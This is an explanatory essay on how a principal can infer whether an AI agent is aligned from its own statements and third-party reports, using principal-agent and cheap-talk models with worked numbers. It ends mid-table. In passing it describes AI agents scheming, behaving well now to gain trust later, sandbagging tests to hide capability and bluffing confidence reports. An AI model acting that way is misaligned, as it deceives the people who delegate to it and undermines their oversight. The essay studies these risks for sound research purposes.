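# How principals infer an agent's true preferences from stated intentions and third-party reports

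## What the principal is trying to learn

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, whose aims may differ from her own. Examples include shareholders delegating to a board of directors, voters to their representatives and employers to their staff. Economists have studied these problems for half a century, and a growing literature applies their analysis to AI systems that write code, place trades or manage correspondence on someone's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that an AI agent may be working for other agents, with objectives unknown to the person who relies on it.

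The principal usually cannot observe what the agent wants, but she can ask the agent and others who have dealt with it or examined it. How much she learns depends on how likely she would be to get the same answers if the agent had different preferences.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a principal can delegate a task or drop it. She wants to know the agent's type, a private characteristic that is either aligned or misaligned. An aligned agent wants what she wants, and a misaligned agent does not. Delegating to an aligned agent yields 10, delegating to a misaligned one yields −30, and dropping the task yields 0. If p is her probability that the agent is aligned, her expected payoff from delegating is 10p − 30(1 − p), or 40p − 30, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.75. This threshold rises with the possible loss, reaching 0.9 if delegating to a misaligned agent yields −90.

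Her probability before she hears anything, the prior, is 0.6. At 0.6 delegation is worth minus 6, so she keeps the task unless some report changes her mind. Bayes' rule gives the probability she should hold afterwards, the posterior:

P(aligned | report) = P(report | aligned) × P(aligned) ÷ P(report)

where P(report) is the overall chance of hearing that report, from either type. The rule is easier to use in odds. Posterior odds equal prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is from an aligned agent than from a misaligned one. Her prior odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. She therefore needs a report with a likelihood ratio above 2.

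Now the agent tells her, "I share your aims." An aligned agent says this because it is true, but a misaligned agent also says it, to get the task. If both types are certain to say it, her posterior is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6, the same as her prior. It is also 0.6 if each type says it only 70% of the time, because both are still equally likely to say it.

The principal instead consults a reporter, a third party with its own information about the agent. The reporter calls 90% of aligned agents "aligned", but also 30% of misaligned ones, so the likelihood ratio for that report is 3. Hearing it raises the principal's odds that the agent is aligned from 1.5 to 4.5, which is a probability of 0.818.

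| What the principal hears | Chance if aligned | Chance if misaligned | Likelihood ratio | Posterior | Value of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: "I share your aims" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.600 | −6.0 |
| Reporter: "aligned" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.818 | +2.7 |
| Reporter: "misaligned" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.176 | −22.9 |

The reporter says "aligned" 66% of the time, so before hearing the report the principal can expect to gain 1.8 by following it. Knowing the agent's type for certain would be worth 6. A report can be informative but still useless to her. If the reporter said "aligned" of half the misaligned agents, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.8 and the posterior would be 0.73, which is higher than her prior but below the threshold. She would then turn the agent down whatever the report said.

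The reporter's percentages were assumed, but when a speaker cares what the listener will do, such percentages have to follow from the speaker's motives. Suppose the principal believed that only aligned agents say "I share your aims", and delegated whenever she heard it. A misaligned agent would notice and say it too, making her belief false. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour and belief in which each side does the best it can given what the other does, and the listener's posteriors follow, by Bayes' rule, from how each type actually speaks. The listener allows for the speaker's motives and the speaker knows that she does, which could start an endless chain of guesses about guesses. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, credits John Harsanyi with ending the chain by giving both sides a common prior over the hidden types. In the example's equilibrium, which economists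 call babbling, both types profess the same aims and the principal ignores what they say.

The same reasoning rules out honest reporting in less obvious cases. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user hires it and that reports beforehand how confident it is of success. The paper proves that truthful reporting by strategic agents cannot be an equilibrium. If the user took every report at face value, she would treat a failure after a confident report as an honest mistake, so the agent could bluff without penalty.

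### Hidden preferences and hidden actions

A principal cannot see what an agent wants or what it does once it has the task. A hidden type, such as the agent's preferences, causes the problem economists call adverse selection. The usual example is a seller who knows that a used car is bad. Hidden action causes moral hazard, as when an employee works less hard because nobody is watching.

The practical reason to distinguish the two is that their remedies differ. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a gold miner whose employer sees only what the mine yields. If the miner works hard, the find is worth $2,000 with probability two thirds and $500 otherwise; shirking reverses these probabilities. Under a fixed wage the miner shirks, the employer pays nothing, and her expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the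 large find makes effort worthwhile to the miner and raises the expected profit to about $1,433. The employer can solve her problem without learning more about what the miner wants because she already knows that the miner prefers money to effort. A principal who does not know whether her agent is aligned cannot be as sure which bonus would change its behavior.

In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, Tian (2026) analyses agents with both private information and private actions, and shows that removing only one of these frictions does not in general restore the outcome a fully informed principal could reach. Even if the principal knew an agent's type perfectly, she would still have to consider what it does unobserved, unless its aims coincided with hers.

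A second distinction is between cheap talk and evidence. Economists use "cheap talk" for statements like "I share your aims", which require no sacrifice, bind nobody and cannot be checked. A log of past transactions or a passed examination is evidence, because not every type of agent could produce it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) bases its theory of AI agents on a similar asymmetry. An agent can hide a capability by underperforming on a test, but it cannot pass a test that is beyond it, so a pass sets a lower bound on its capability. The paper assumes no such limit on reports about preferences. When agents differ only in how far their aims depart from the principal's, every type can submit every report. Evidence about preferences is therefore mostly indirect, and comes from what an agent has done or was willing to give up.

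### What a true preference is, and how a report of it can mislead

When applied to a person, "true preferences" ordinarily means a ranking of outcomes that she holds, could state if asked, and acts on when she bears the consequences. Her stated preference can differ from her revealed preference, which is the ranking that best explains her choices in such cases. For example, she may sincerely say that she values caution yet keep her savings in one company's stock.

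It is less clear what would make a claim about an AI system's preferences true. Bergemann and colleagues offer three readings of such preferences. Literally, they are whatever the system's training reinforced. Metaphorically, they are shorthand for a coherent pattern of choice, whatever goes on inside the system. Normatively, they are a standard of consistency that systems competing in markets might be expected to approach, since an incoherent chooser can be exploited. Hila likewise describes an AI system's departure from its user's objective more as a disposition produced by its training and settings than as an intention.

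The behavioural reading is enough for a principal, who needs to know how the agent will choose once it has the task. It also lets her measure the agent's preferences without asking it anything. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports such a measurement for Llama 3.1, a small language model, in an investment task. After fine-tuning toward risk-aversion coefficients of 0.0045 and 0.0001, the model's choices implied coefficients of 0.00456 and 0.000087, respectively. The agreement is close, but it comes from one narrow setting where the principal could write down the preference she wanted.

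Reports about preferences can be wrong because the speaker lies, because the speaker does not know, or because there is no stable preference to report. Lying is the case already discussed, in which the misaligned agent copies the aligned agent's words. To deal with it, the principal needs to consider the speaker's motives, and can sometimes change them.

Sincere agents can still mislead a principal if they are wrong about their own preferences. Suppose agents truthfully report what they believe about themselves, and 80% of aligned agents and 60% of misaligned ones believe they share the principal's aims. An agent's claim to share those aims then has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, and the posterior probability that the agent is aligned is 0.67. Rewarding candour would not help, since these agents are already candid. Language models may have this problem because, according to Rauba and colleagues,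 they typically compose explanations of their decisions after the fact. Third parties can also be sincerely mistaken about an agent.

The example assumes that the agent's type is fixed before anyone speaks, so an unstable preference is harder to fit into it. An agent might act as the principal wishes when instructions come in one form and against her wishes when they come in another. Its answer to a question may then be accurate for the setting in which she asked it but useless for the setting in which it will work. She has to ask how the agent behaves under the conditions of the task, or test it under them, because better questions about a single, general preference do not help. Bergemann and colleagues concede that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and suggest reading their results as holding for a given prompt.

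### Language-model systems as agents

Rauba and colleagues argue that systems built from several language models already present a principal-agent problem. In the systems they describe, a supervisor, human or model, splits a job into subtasks, assigns each to a specialised model and combines the results. The supervisor does not see everything a sub-agent has read, because each works within its own context window, the limited text a model can consider. Nobody can read a model's aims from its parameters, and the supervisor may see only part of its intermediate reasoning, or none of it.

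Inspecting everything could take a human supervisor longer than doing the job. A supervising model is limited by its context window, and models tend to lose track of information in very long texts. Rauba and colleagues add that if full inspection were easy, there would be little reason to delegate. That seems right, though a principal may also delegate because the agent is more able than she is.

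Rauba and colleagues then sort scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system, into the two classical categories. If a system already acts against its principal and conceals it, the problem is hidden action. If it behaves well for now to be trusted with more later, it is managing her beliefs about its type. The line between the categories is less sharp than in the textbook because it is unclear what counts as signing a contract with an AI system. They suggest public deployment. On that view, the running example takes place just before deployment, when a misaligned agent gains most from looking aligned.

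The position paper by Rauba and colleagues reports no experiment of its own. The evidence it cites for divergent goals comes largely from simulated settings in which models faced replacement or a conflict of goals, and it does not supply a figure for the prior in any ordinary deployment. To the objection that language models may not be rational maximisers, Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train them to optimise objectives. That reply is insufficient, because a system trained on an objective may not pursue it, or any other objective, consistently across situations. The principal-agent framework describes what to expect if a system's aims diverge and it responds to incentives, but it does not establish whether a given system meets either condition.

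### When delegation to a doubtful agent pays

The classical condition for delegating is that the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) takes this condition from Wouter Dessein (2002) and applies it to AI decision support. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), Herrmann, Qian and colleagues object that such models assume the principal knows how far apart her preferences and the agent's are. They treat her as uncertain about the agent's values, accuracy and reach (the range of decisions open to the agent).

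Herrmann and colleagues' conditions for delegation depend on how much the principal hands over. Universal delegation means being willing to give the agent any decision. When the two share values, it requires what they call total trust, meaning that whenever she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must also expect at least t. When their values may differ, the requirement is stricter, given some assumptions about the range of possible acts. Whatever beliefs and values she learns the agent has, the agent must prefer every act she would then prefer. A principal who assigns any probability to a misaligned type, even 1%, fails this test. The threshold of 0.75 applies to the narrower case of delegating one task with known payoffs.

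For limited tasks, Herrmann and colleagues compare the results each party's decisions would bring. In one example, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Always opening it would bring her 2.00 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he decides, but he values every outcome either 4 higher or 3 lower than she does, and she does not know which. Over the twelve equally likely cases, his decisions would bring her an average of 1.92. If he shared her values, they would bring her 2.33. His misalignment therefore loses her slightly more than his better information gains her, so she should decide for herself. The paper's scoring rule shows a wider gap because its total for Bob leaves out two favourable cases listed in its appendix, but it leads to the same conclusion.

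A companion example, meant to show misalignment doing no harm, does not work as published. The box now holds −400, 25, 100 or 225, and Alice would never open it. Bob can again exclude one wrong value, and he weighs each sum by its square root. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should hire him for a fee of 50. But if he behaves as they describe, his decisions earn her about 23 on average before the fee. She should refuse at 50 and hire him for less than about 23, so the example still supports the general claim that a misaligned agent can be worth having.

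The options an agent has access to can matter more than either the agent's values or accuracy. In another example, Alice and Bob think alike and have the same values, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to those three plus two better ones. Her average return is 0.67 a box and his is 1.9, so she could pay him up to about 1.2 and still gain. An agent's wider access can also expose the principal to worse decisions than any she would have faced alone.

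The work discussed so far treats delegation as a choice between full discretion and none. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who can limit both how many people an AI may select for a treatment and how much it learns about them. They describe which pairs of best-case and worst-case payoffs she can achieve, which is useful to a principal who will not quantify her prior. In an earlier draft, they found that without limits on how likely treatment is to succeed, each gain in the best-case payoff lowers the worst-case payoff by the same amount.

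Bergemann and colleagues use a prior and derive a limit on what the agent may do. In their model, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent sees it but the principal does not. The agent wants to go higher by a fixed amount, its bias, and the principal loses the square of any error. If she lets the agent choose freely, her average loss is the square of the mean bias plus the variance of her beliefs about it, so uncertainty about the bias adds to her loss, as bias itself does. Provided that no possible bias is too large, her best policy is to forbid actions above 1 minus the square root of that sum. She cannot do better by letting the agent choose among limits by reporting its bias, because more biased agents want looser limits and she wants tighter ones for them.

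In this model, the 0.6 prior means a 60% chance that the agent has no bias and a 40% chance that its bias is 0.5. The principal loses 0.100 on average if she gives the agent full discretion, and 0.083 if she acts alone and chooses the midpoint. If she caps the agent's choice at 0.68, her average loss falls to 0.046. She therefore delegates with a cap, even though a 60% chance of alignment would not justify full discretion, and she sets the cap without asking the agent anything.

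## What an agent can credibly say at no cost

The principal learns nothing from "I share your aims" when both types of agent say it. She can learn more from other costless statements, depending on what each type wants her to believe.

### When every type wants the same thing

In the example of a task to delegate or drop, both types of agent want the task, and either can say anything. If one message led the principal to delegate more often than another, both types would send only the more successful one. Every message that agents send must therefore lead her to delegate equally often. Her posteriors after those messages average to her prior of 0.6, so at least one of them is no higher than 0.6. That is below her threshold of 0.75, so she drops the task after that message. She must then drop it after all the others too, as she would have done without asking.

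The agent's words can still shift her beliefs a little. Some answers might leave her at 0.7 and others at 0.5, because an agent that expects a refusal whatever it says has no reason to choose its words carefully. Neither figure reaches the threshold, so her decision stays the same. *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) proves the general result for cases where the listener has two options and every type of speaker ranks them the same way.

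When a principal has three options, what an agent says can be informative even if all agents rank the options the same way. *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes on cheap talk (Wolitzky, 2024), gives an example that can be retold as a hiring decision. An agent suits exactly one of two jobs, with equal probability. Whichever it suits, the agent values job 2 at 2, job 1 at 1 and no job at 0. The principal gains a third from a good match and loses 1 from a bad one, so she hires only if she is at least 75% sure of the match, and without talk she hires nobody. Suppose agents who suit job 2 always say so, while agents who suit job 1 admit it two thirds of the time and otherwise claim to suit job 2. The principal gives job 1 to those who say they suit it. When an agent claims to suit job 2, she is exactly 75% sure that the claim is true, so hiring and not hiring are equally good for her, and she hires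 half of those who make it. Both statements are worth 1 to the agent on average, so no agent gains by changing what it says.

Agents also gain nothing by keeping to it. Wolitzky points out that if speakers had even a slight private preference for one outcome over another, that preference would probably determine what they said, regardless of the truth. So it is unclear whether such talk would survive outside the model.

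Talk is much more robust when the agent would also suffer from the principal's mistake. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a firm, Rayco, that wants to give a recruit, Sally, a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If her ability is high, she gets 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one, which bores her. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job, which is too stressful, and 1 from the undemanding one. She tells Rayco the truth, and Rayco believes her. Farrell and Rabin call both types self-signalling because Sally wants Rayco to think she is of a given type if and only if she is. Suppose instead that the demanding job pays better, so that a low-ability Sally gets 2 from it. Both types then claim high ability. Rayco gives her the undemanding job whatever she says, because it initially thought both types equally likely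 and gains 3 from a good match in that job but only 1 from a good match in the demanding one.

Babbling remains an equilibrium even when Sally has no reason to lie. If Rayco ignores everything she says, she may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, Rayco is right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd between people who share a language. They argue that listeners start from what words ordinarily mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the message.

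They accept that talk can be less informative than incentives allow. In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks needs doing. If Rayco does not know, it hires her as a well-paid manager, which is worth 3 to her. If she tells it, Rayco hires her only for that task, which is worth 2 to her. She tells Rayco in one equilibrium, but only because Rayco would interpret even an outright refusal to answer as naming one of the tasks. It is more natural to expect her to keep quiet. An agent whose value to the principal lies in what it knows may have the same reason to say little.

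### How much an agent with a known bias can say

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cases where the principal's and agent's interests partly conflict. In the standard version of their model, as in Bergemann and colleagues' model of capped discretion, the state is a number between 0 and 1 that only the agent sees. Unlike in that model, the agent only sends a message, and the principal chooses the action. The principal wants the action to equal the state, while the agent wants it to equal the state plus a known bias, b. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one they want.

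The agent cannot credibly report an exact number here. If the principal took reports at face value, the agent would add b to the true number. If she subtracted b from every report, the agent would add 2b, and the agent would offset any larger discount in the same way. Farrell and Rabin point out that talk can be meaningful without being precise. If the principal's belief can take only a few values, the agent may report truthfully because any exaggeration would move her belief too far.

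To see how few, take two neighbouring actions that the agent can bring about. In state θ it wants θ + b, and it picks whichever action is nearer. It therefore switches from the lower to the higher action at the state where θ + b lies halfway between them. All states below that point lead to the lower action and all states above it to the higher one, so the messages divide the line into intervals. A principal who hears that the state is in some interval does best to choose its midpoint. Let x, y and z be three successive boundaries. The agent must be indifferent at y, so

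y + b = ½ [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

which rearranges to

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length d, their lengths add up to Nd + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since d must be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1, which limits how large N can be.

For b = 0.2, that expression is 0.8 with two intervals and 2.4 with three, so two is the maximum. The cut at 0.1 makes them 0.1 and 0.9 long, and the principal chooses the midpoint of whichever one the agent reports, 0.05 or 0.55. In state 0.1, the agent wants 0.3, which is 0.25 from either action. In state 0.05, it wants 0.25 but accepts 0.05 because 0.55 is further away.

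An interval of length L leaves an average squared error of L²/12, and the state falls in it with probability L. With intervals of length 0.1 and 0.9, the principal's expected loss is therefore (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or 0.0608, compared with 1/12, or 0.0833, with no talk. Nine times in ten she hears the higher message and learns very little, since it moves her action only from 0.50 to 0.55. She learns much more from the rare lower message, which places the state below 0.1.

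| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Cuts | Loss after talk | Loss under full discretion | Loss with a cap at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |

When b is 0.25 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling. Crawford and Sobel prove the partition result for a much wider class of preferences. Under further assumptions, they also show that the listener does better as the two parties' preferences converge.

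The last two columns compare talk with delegation, using the cap that Bergemann and colleagues derive, which is 1 − b for a known bias. In every row the principal would do better by letting the agent choose than by asking it for a report and deciding herself. Wolitzky attributes the difference to commitment. If the principal only listens, she will use whatever she learns in her own interest, and an agent that foresees this says less. Handing over the decision prevents her from doing this. The comparison reverses for larger biases. At b = 0.3, full discretion would lose her 0.09, which is more than she would lose by deciding without any information.

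Talk is limited partly because the possible states are close together. In another of Wolitzky's examples, the state can only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. With a bias of 3/16, an agent in state 0 wants the principal to think the state is ¼, because that puts her action only 1/16 from the one it wants. With a bias below 1/8, it would tell the truth, because even the smallest possible lie would push her action past the one it wants by more than the bias.

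Babbling is still an equilibrium at b = 0.2, but there are reasons to expect an informative outcome instead. Wolitzky describes a test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which an equilibrium fails if an agent in the lowest state would want to prove its state if it could. In state 0 the agent wants an action of 0.2. Babbling gives it 0.5, which is 0.3 too high, while proving its state would give it 0, which is only 0.2 too low. It would therefore like to confess, and a confession from an agent known to exaggerate upwards is hard to doubt. With two messages the agent gets 0.05, which is closer to 0.2 than 0 is, so it no longer wants to confess. In this model only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes the test. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) also supports an informative outcome. When higher states always go with higher messages and higher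 messages with higher actions, only one equilibrium survives the repeated removal of dominated strategies, and players who keep adjusting to each other's behaviour converge on it.

### When the agent is reporting on itself

The same model can describe an agent talking about its own character. The state is the agent's trustworthiness, measured by the discretion the principal would grant if she knew everything about the agent, and the action is the discretion she does grant. An agent whose trustworthiness is θ wants discretion of θ + b. When b = 0.2, the least trustworthy tenth of agents say that they are and receive 0.05, while all the others receive 0.55.

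That reasonably describes an agent whose weakness is a lack of skill. Like Sally facing a job she cannot handle, the agent may want somewhat more latitude than it merits, but not so much that it fails at the work. The principal can then give some weight to a statement like "this task is beyond me".

Costless messages fail when the principal needs to learn whether the agent means to misuse its discretion. An agent that does wants as much discretion as it can get, and the least trustworthy agents may want the most. If one message brought more discretion than another, the less trustworthy agents would send it and the more trustworthy agents would send the other. The principal would then know that the agents requesting more discretion merit less, and she would refuse them. In equilibrium, therefore, every message must bring the same amount. Farrell and Rabin mention this possibility in a footnote,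 where Sally's wishes run against the truth, and observe that it is no more damaging than having every type want the same thing.

### Claims that compare

An agent with every reason to exaggerate can still be credible when praising itself in one respect means criticizing itself in another. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, give the example of a professor who would call every student excellent, so employers learn nothing when she praises any one of them. Employers may still believe her when she ranks one student above another.

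Suppose the degrees to which an agent cares about speed and thoroughness are independent draws from the uniform distribution on 0 to 1. The principal decides how much to rely on the agent for urgent jobs and for careful ones, and wants each level of reliance to match the corresponding trait. The agent wants both levels to be higher than that by b. If b is 0.3, the agent cannot credibly say anything about either trait alone, but it can credibly say which is stronger. "I care more about speed than thoroughness" raises the principal's estimate for speed from 1/2 to 2/3, the average of the larger of two such draws, and lowers her estimate for thoroughness to 1/3.

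Would the agent reverse the ranking? Write s and t for its true speed and thoroughness, with s larger. Its total loss is the sum of (s + b − a₁)² and (t + b − a₂)², where a₁ and a₂ are the principal's choices. Reversing the ranking swaps a₁ and a₂, so when the squares are multiplied out only the cross terms change. The honest ranking comes out ahead by

(2/3)[(s + b) − (t + b)] = (2/3)(s − t)

which is positive whatever the size of b. The bias pushes equally hard on both traits and cancels. The principal's expected loss per trait falls from 0.0833 to 0.0556, which is lower than the 0.0608 she achieved in one dimension with a bias of only 0.2.

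Chakraborty and Harbaugh argue that a ranking is credible because both parties want more reliance where the trait is stronger, even though they disagree about how much. In the uniform case with N traits, a complete ranking leaves a loss of 1/(6(N + 1)) per trait, or 0.0167 for nine traits. As the number of traits grows, the principal can learn almost everything the agent knows from the ranking. Giving the agent full discretion does not improve with more traits, because an agent that wanted the maximum on every issue would take it.

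A speaker may prefer to give a coarse ranking rather than a complete one. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a professor with three students. The middle student is unlikely to get a job if employers see the complete ranking, so the professor may do better to present the top two as a group. A stock analyst's "buy" list works the same way, and is credible only because other stocks are on the "sell" list.

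Comparisons are less credible when the agent has more reason to exaggerate one side than the other. If the agent wanted the principal's extra reliance on it to be 0.1 greater for careful jobs than for urgent ones, it would gain by misreporting the order whenever speed was ahead by less than 0.1. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that comparisons remain credible when such differences are small, but often not when they are larger, as when an analyst earns more for promoting one particular stock. With enough independent issues, some will be similar enough to compare.

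For a principal worried about misaligned aims, the asymmetry is usually severe. "I care more about your instructions than about my own goals" is a comparison, but every agent knows she wants only the first, so even a misaligned agent has reason to say it. The ranking of speed and thoroughness has another limitation. Her estimates of the two add up to 1 both before and after she hears it, so she can use it to decide which work to give the agent but not to judge whether the agent is better overall than she thought.

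Comparative statements may also depend on the speaker's indifference, as in the hiring example with three options. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who cares only about making a sale. Naming the better good raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer also gains. But the seller does equally well by naming the worse good if the buyer believes it, so a small hidden commission could decide which one the seller recommends. The agent that wants to be relied on in the right place has a reason to rank its traits correctly, which makes its ranking more robust.

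### Statements of intention

An agent can also say what it is going to do. It has not yet made that choice, and what it then wants to do can depend on whether the principal believes the statement.

The usual illustration is the stag hunt, in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose the principal and the agent each decide, at the same time, whether to commit to a joint project or play safe. The payoffs below list the agent's first and come from Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990).

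| | Principal commits | Principal plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Agent plays safe | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to commit, and also for both to play safe. If the principal thinks the agent will commit with probability q, her expected payoff is 9q from committing and 7 + q from playing safe, so she commits only if q is at least 7/8. The agent could apparently reassure her by saying "I will commit".

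Aumann objects that an agent would say it intends to commit even if it intended to play safe. An agent that intends to commit gets 9 if the principal commits and 0 if she does not. An agent that intends to play safe gets 8 if she commits and 7 if she does not. Both want her to commit, so she learns nothing from the announcement about which kind of agent she faces.

The disagreement depends on two conditions that Farrell and Rabin distinguish. A statement of intention is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. "I will commit" is self-committing, because an agent that expects the principal to commit prefers 9 to 8. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. "I will commit" is not self-signalling, because an agent that plans to play safe also wants the principal to believe it. Farrell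 and Rabin acknowledged the force of Aumann's argument but still expected talk to help the two sides coordinate. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes an earlier suggestion by Farrell that the order of events matters. A speaker that chooses its words before its action may choose the action on the assumption that it was believed. If it has already chosen the action, its words are only an attempt to influence the listener. Charness's laboratory results broadly fit this suggestion, though other experiments support Aumann more.

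Baliga and Morris show that when the speaker has a hidden type, the need for self-signalling follows from ordinary equilibrium reasoning. In their example, two firms decide whether to invest, and each receives 100 if both do. The second firm's cost is 90. The first firm's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only the first firm knows which. At a cost of 110, it will never invest. Even if the second firm expected the first to invest whenever its cost was 90, the second firm's expected gain from investing would be 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90, or −10, so without talk neither firm invests.

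Now suppose the first firm can announce its cost, and each firm also receives an amount x whenever the other invests. If x is −1, a high-cost firm loses 1 when the second firm invests, so it admits its high cost to discourage the investment. The second firm can therefore believe an announcement of low cost, and both firms invest when it hears one. If x is +1, a high-cost firm gains 1 when the second firm invests, even if it doesn't invest itself, so it claims to have low costs. The second firm can no longer tell the two types apart, and investment stops, even though joint investment would be worth more to both firms than when x is −1.

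Baliga and Morris credit V. Bhaskar with noticing that only the high-cost firm's x matters. This suggests that a principal should consider what an agent that will not keep its word would gain from her trust. If it would gain anything, its promise is uninformative. If she can arrange for an agent to gain from her trust only by doing what it said, an agent that does not intend to do it has no reason to ask for her trust.

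### Speakers whose bias is unknown

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the principal knows the agent's bias exactly and can allow for it. More often, she does not know whether the agent is biased. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, study investors who hear from an analyst whose interests may or may not match theirs. In their model, any uncertainty about the analyst's incentives makes full revelation impossible, and coarse ratings like those brokerages use emerge in equilibrium. Under certain conditions, an analyst whose interests match the investors' can credibly convey bad news but never good news.

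A small model with the running example's prior shows why. The state is again uniform on 0 to 1. Sixty percent of agents are aligned and want the principal's action to match the state, while the rest want it as high as possible whatever the state. Misaligned agents always send whichever message produces the highest action. They would never report a low state, so an aligned agent can report one exactly and the principal will act on it. But when the state is 0.9, an aligned agent sends the same message as a misaligned one, and the principal can't tell which type sent it.

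Suppose aligned agents report the state exactly up to a cut-off c and say "high" above it. The average state among all who say "high", including the misaligned, is (1 − 0.6c²) ÷ [2(1 − 0.6c)]. An aligned agent at the cut-off must be indifferent between reporting exactly and saying "high", so this average must equal c. Solving 0.6c² − 2c + 1 = 0 gives c = 0.613. The principal learns every state below 0.613 from aligned agents and chooses 0.613 whenever she hears "high". Her expected loss is 0.050, compared with 0.083 without talk. Even if only 1% of agents were misaligned, an honest agent could not convince her that the state was above 0.909.

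The principal also learns about the agent from its advice on the task. Only an aligned agent would report a low state, so hearing "low" raises her probability that the agent is aligned from 0.6 to 1, while hearing "high" lowers it to 0.37. This inference assumes that the agent cares only about the present decision. A misaligned agent that also cared about later tasks might report "low" to earn her trust.

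Uncertainty about motives limits what even an honest speaker can say, but requiring speakers to disclose their bias doesn't always help. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compare it with a situation in which the speaker can reveal its bias only through cheap talk. In many of the cases they consider, both parties can do better without mandatory disclosure.

A principal can do better when she does not know which way an agent is biased. Suppose the agent's bias is either +0.3 or −0.3, with equal probability. If the principal learns which, she learns nothing from the agent's messages, because both biases exceed the limit of 0.25 in size, and her expected loss is 0.0833. If she does not learn which, she can respond to "low" with 0.34 and to "high" with 0.66. An agent with the upward bias then says "low" only when the state is below 0.2, and one with the downward bias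 says it whenever the state is below 0.8. The average state is 0.34 when she hears "low" and 0.66 when she hears "high", so these are her best responses. Her expected loss falls to 0.0577, and the agent's falls from 0.1733 to 0.0901.

The improvement arises because a principal who does not know the direction of the bias interprets "low" differently. If she knew that the agent wanted higher actions, she would take "low" to mean that the state was very low, and would choose an action so near 0 that no agent would be willing to say "low". When the message might equally come from an agent that understates, she chooses 0.34. An agent with the upward bias wants 0.4 when the state is 0.1, so it is now willing to tell her that the state is low. A go-between who garbles the agent's messages can deliberately use a similar effect.

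According to Li and Madarász, hiding the bias can make the more biased type's messages more precise. When the types' biases point in different directions, it may do the same for the less biased type. But disclosure can still help the principal. In the model with 60% aligned agents, a principal who could verify each agent's type would learn the state exactly from the aligned ones and nothing from the rest. Her expected loss would be 0.4 × 0.0833, or 0.033, compared with 0.050 when types are hidden. Secrecy does worse in that model because the misaligned agents always ask for the maximum, so hiding their type doesn't make their messages more informative, and it prevents aligned agents from credibly reporting good news.

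Disclosing a speaker's bias can also do harm when the speaker may have evidence to show. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers an expert who may or may not have verifiable information and can stay silent either way. If the decision-maker knows that the expert wants a higher action, she suspects that silence conceals a low state. When the expert knew nothing, this suspicion moves her further from the best action than if she had not known about the bias. The paper finds that mandatory disclosure hurts her when the bias is small.

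## How people and language models report when interests differ

Cheap-talk theory predicts that an agent with a known bias will reveal only which of a few intervals contains the state, and will reveal nothing once the bias is large. Economists have tested this by giving one person private information and a reason to exaggerate, and in 2026 researchers ran the same kind of test on language models. Both people and models usually revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, which economists call overcommunication or over-revelation.

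### What people say

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) paired students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability and showed the number only to the sender, who plays the agent's part. The sender reported a number to the receiver, or had the computer pick one at random from a set the sender chose, which allowed deliberate vagueness. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9, earning 110 points for matching the true number and fewer the further she was from it. The sender did best if the receiver's action exceeded the true number by d, a bias both players knew. No two students were paired more than once, so a sender could not build a reputation with a receiver.

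The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those Cai and Wang observed. A correlation of 1 between state and message means the message tracks the truth perfectly, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

| Bias d | What the equilibrium reveals | State and message: predicted, observed | Message and action: predicted, observed | State and action: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
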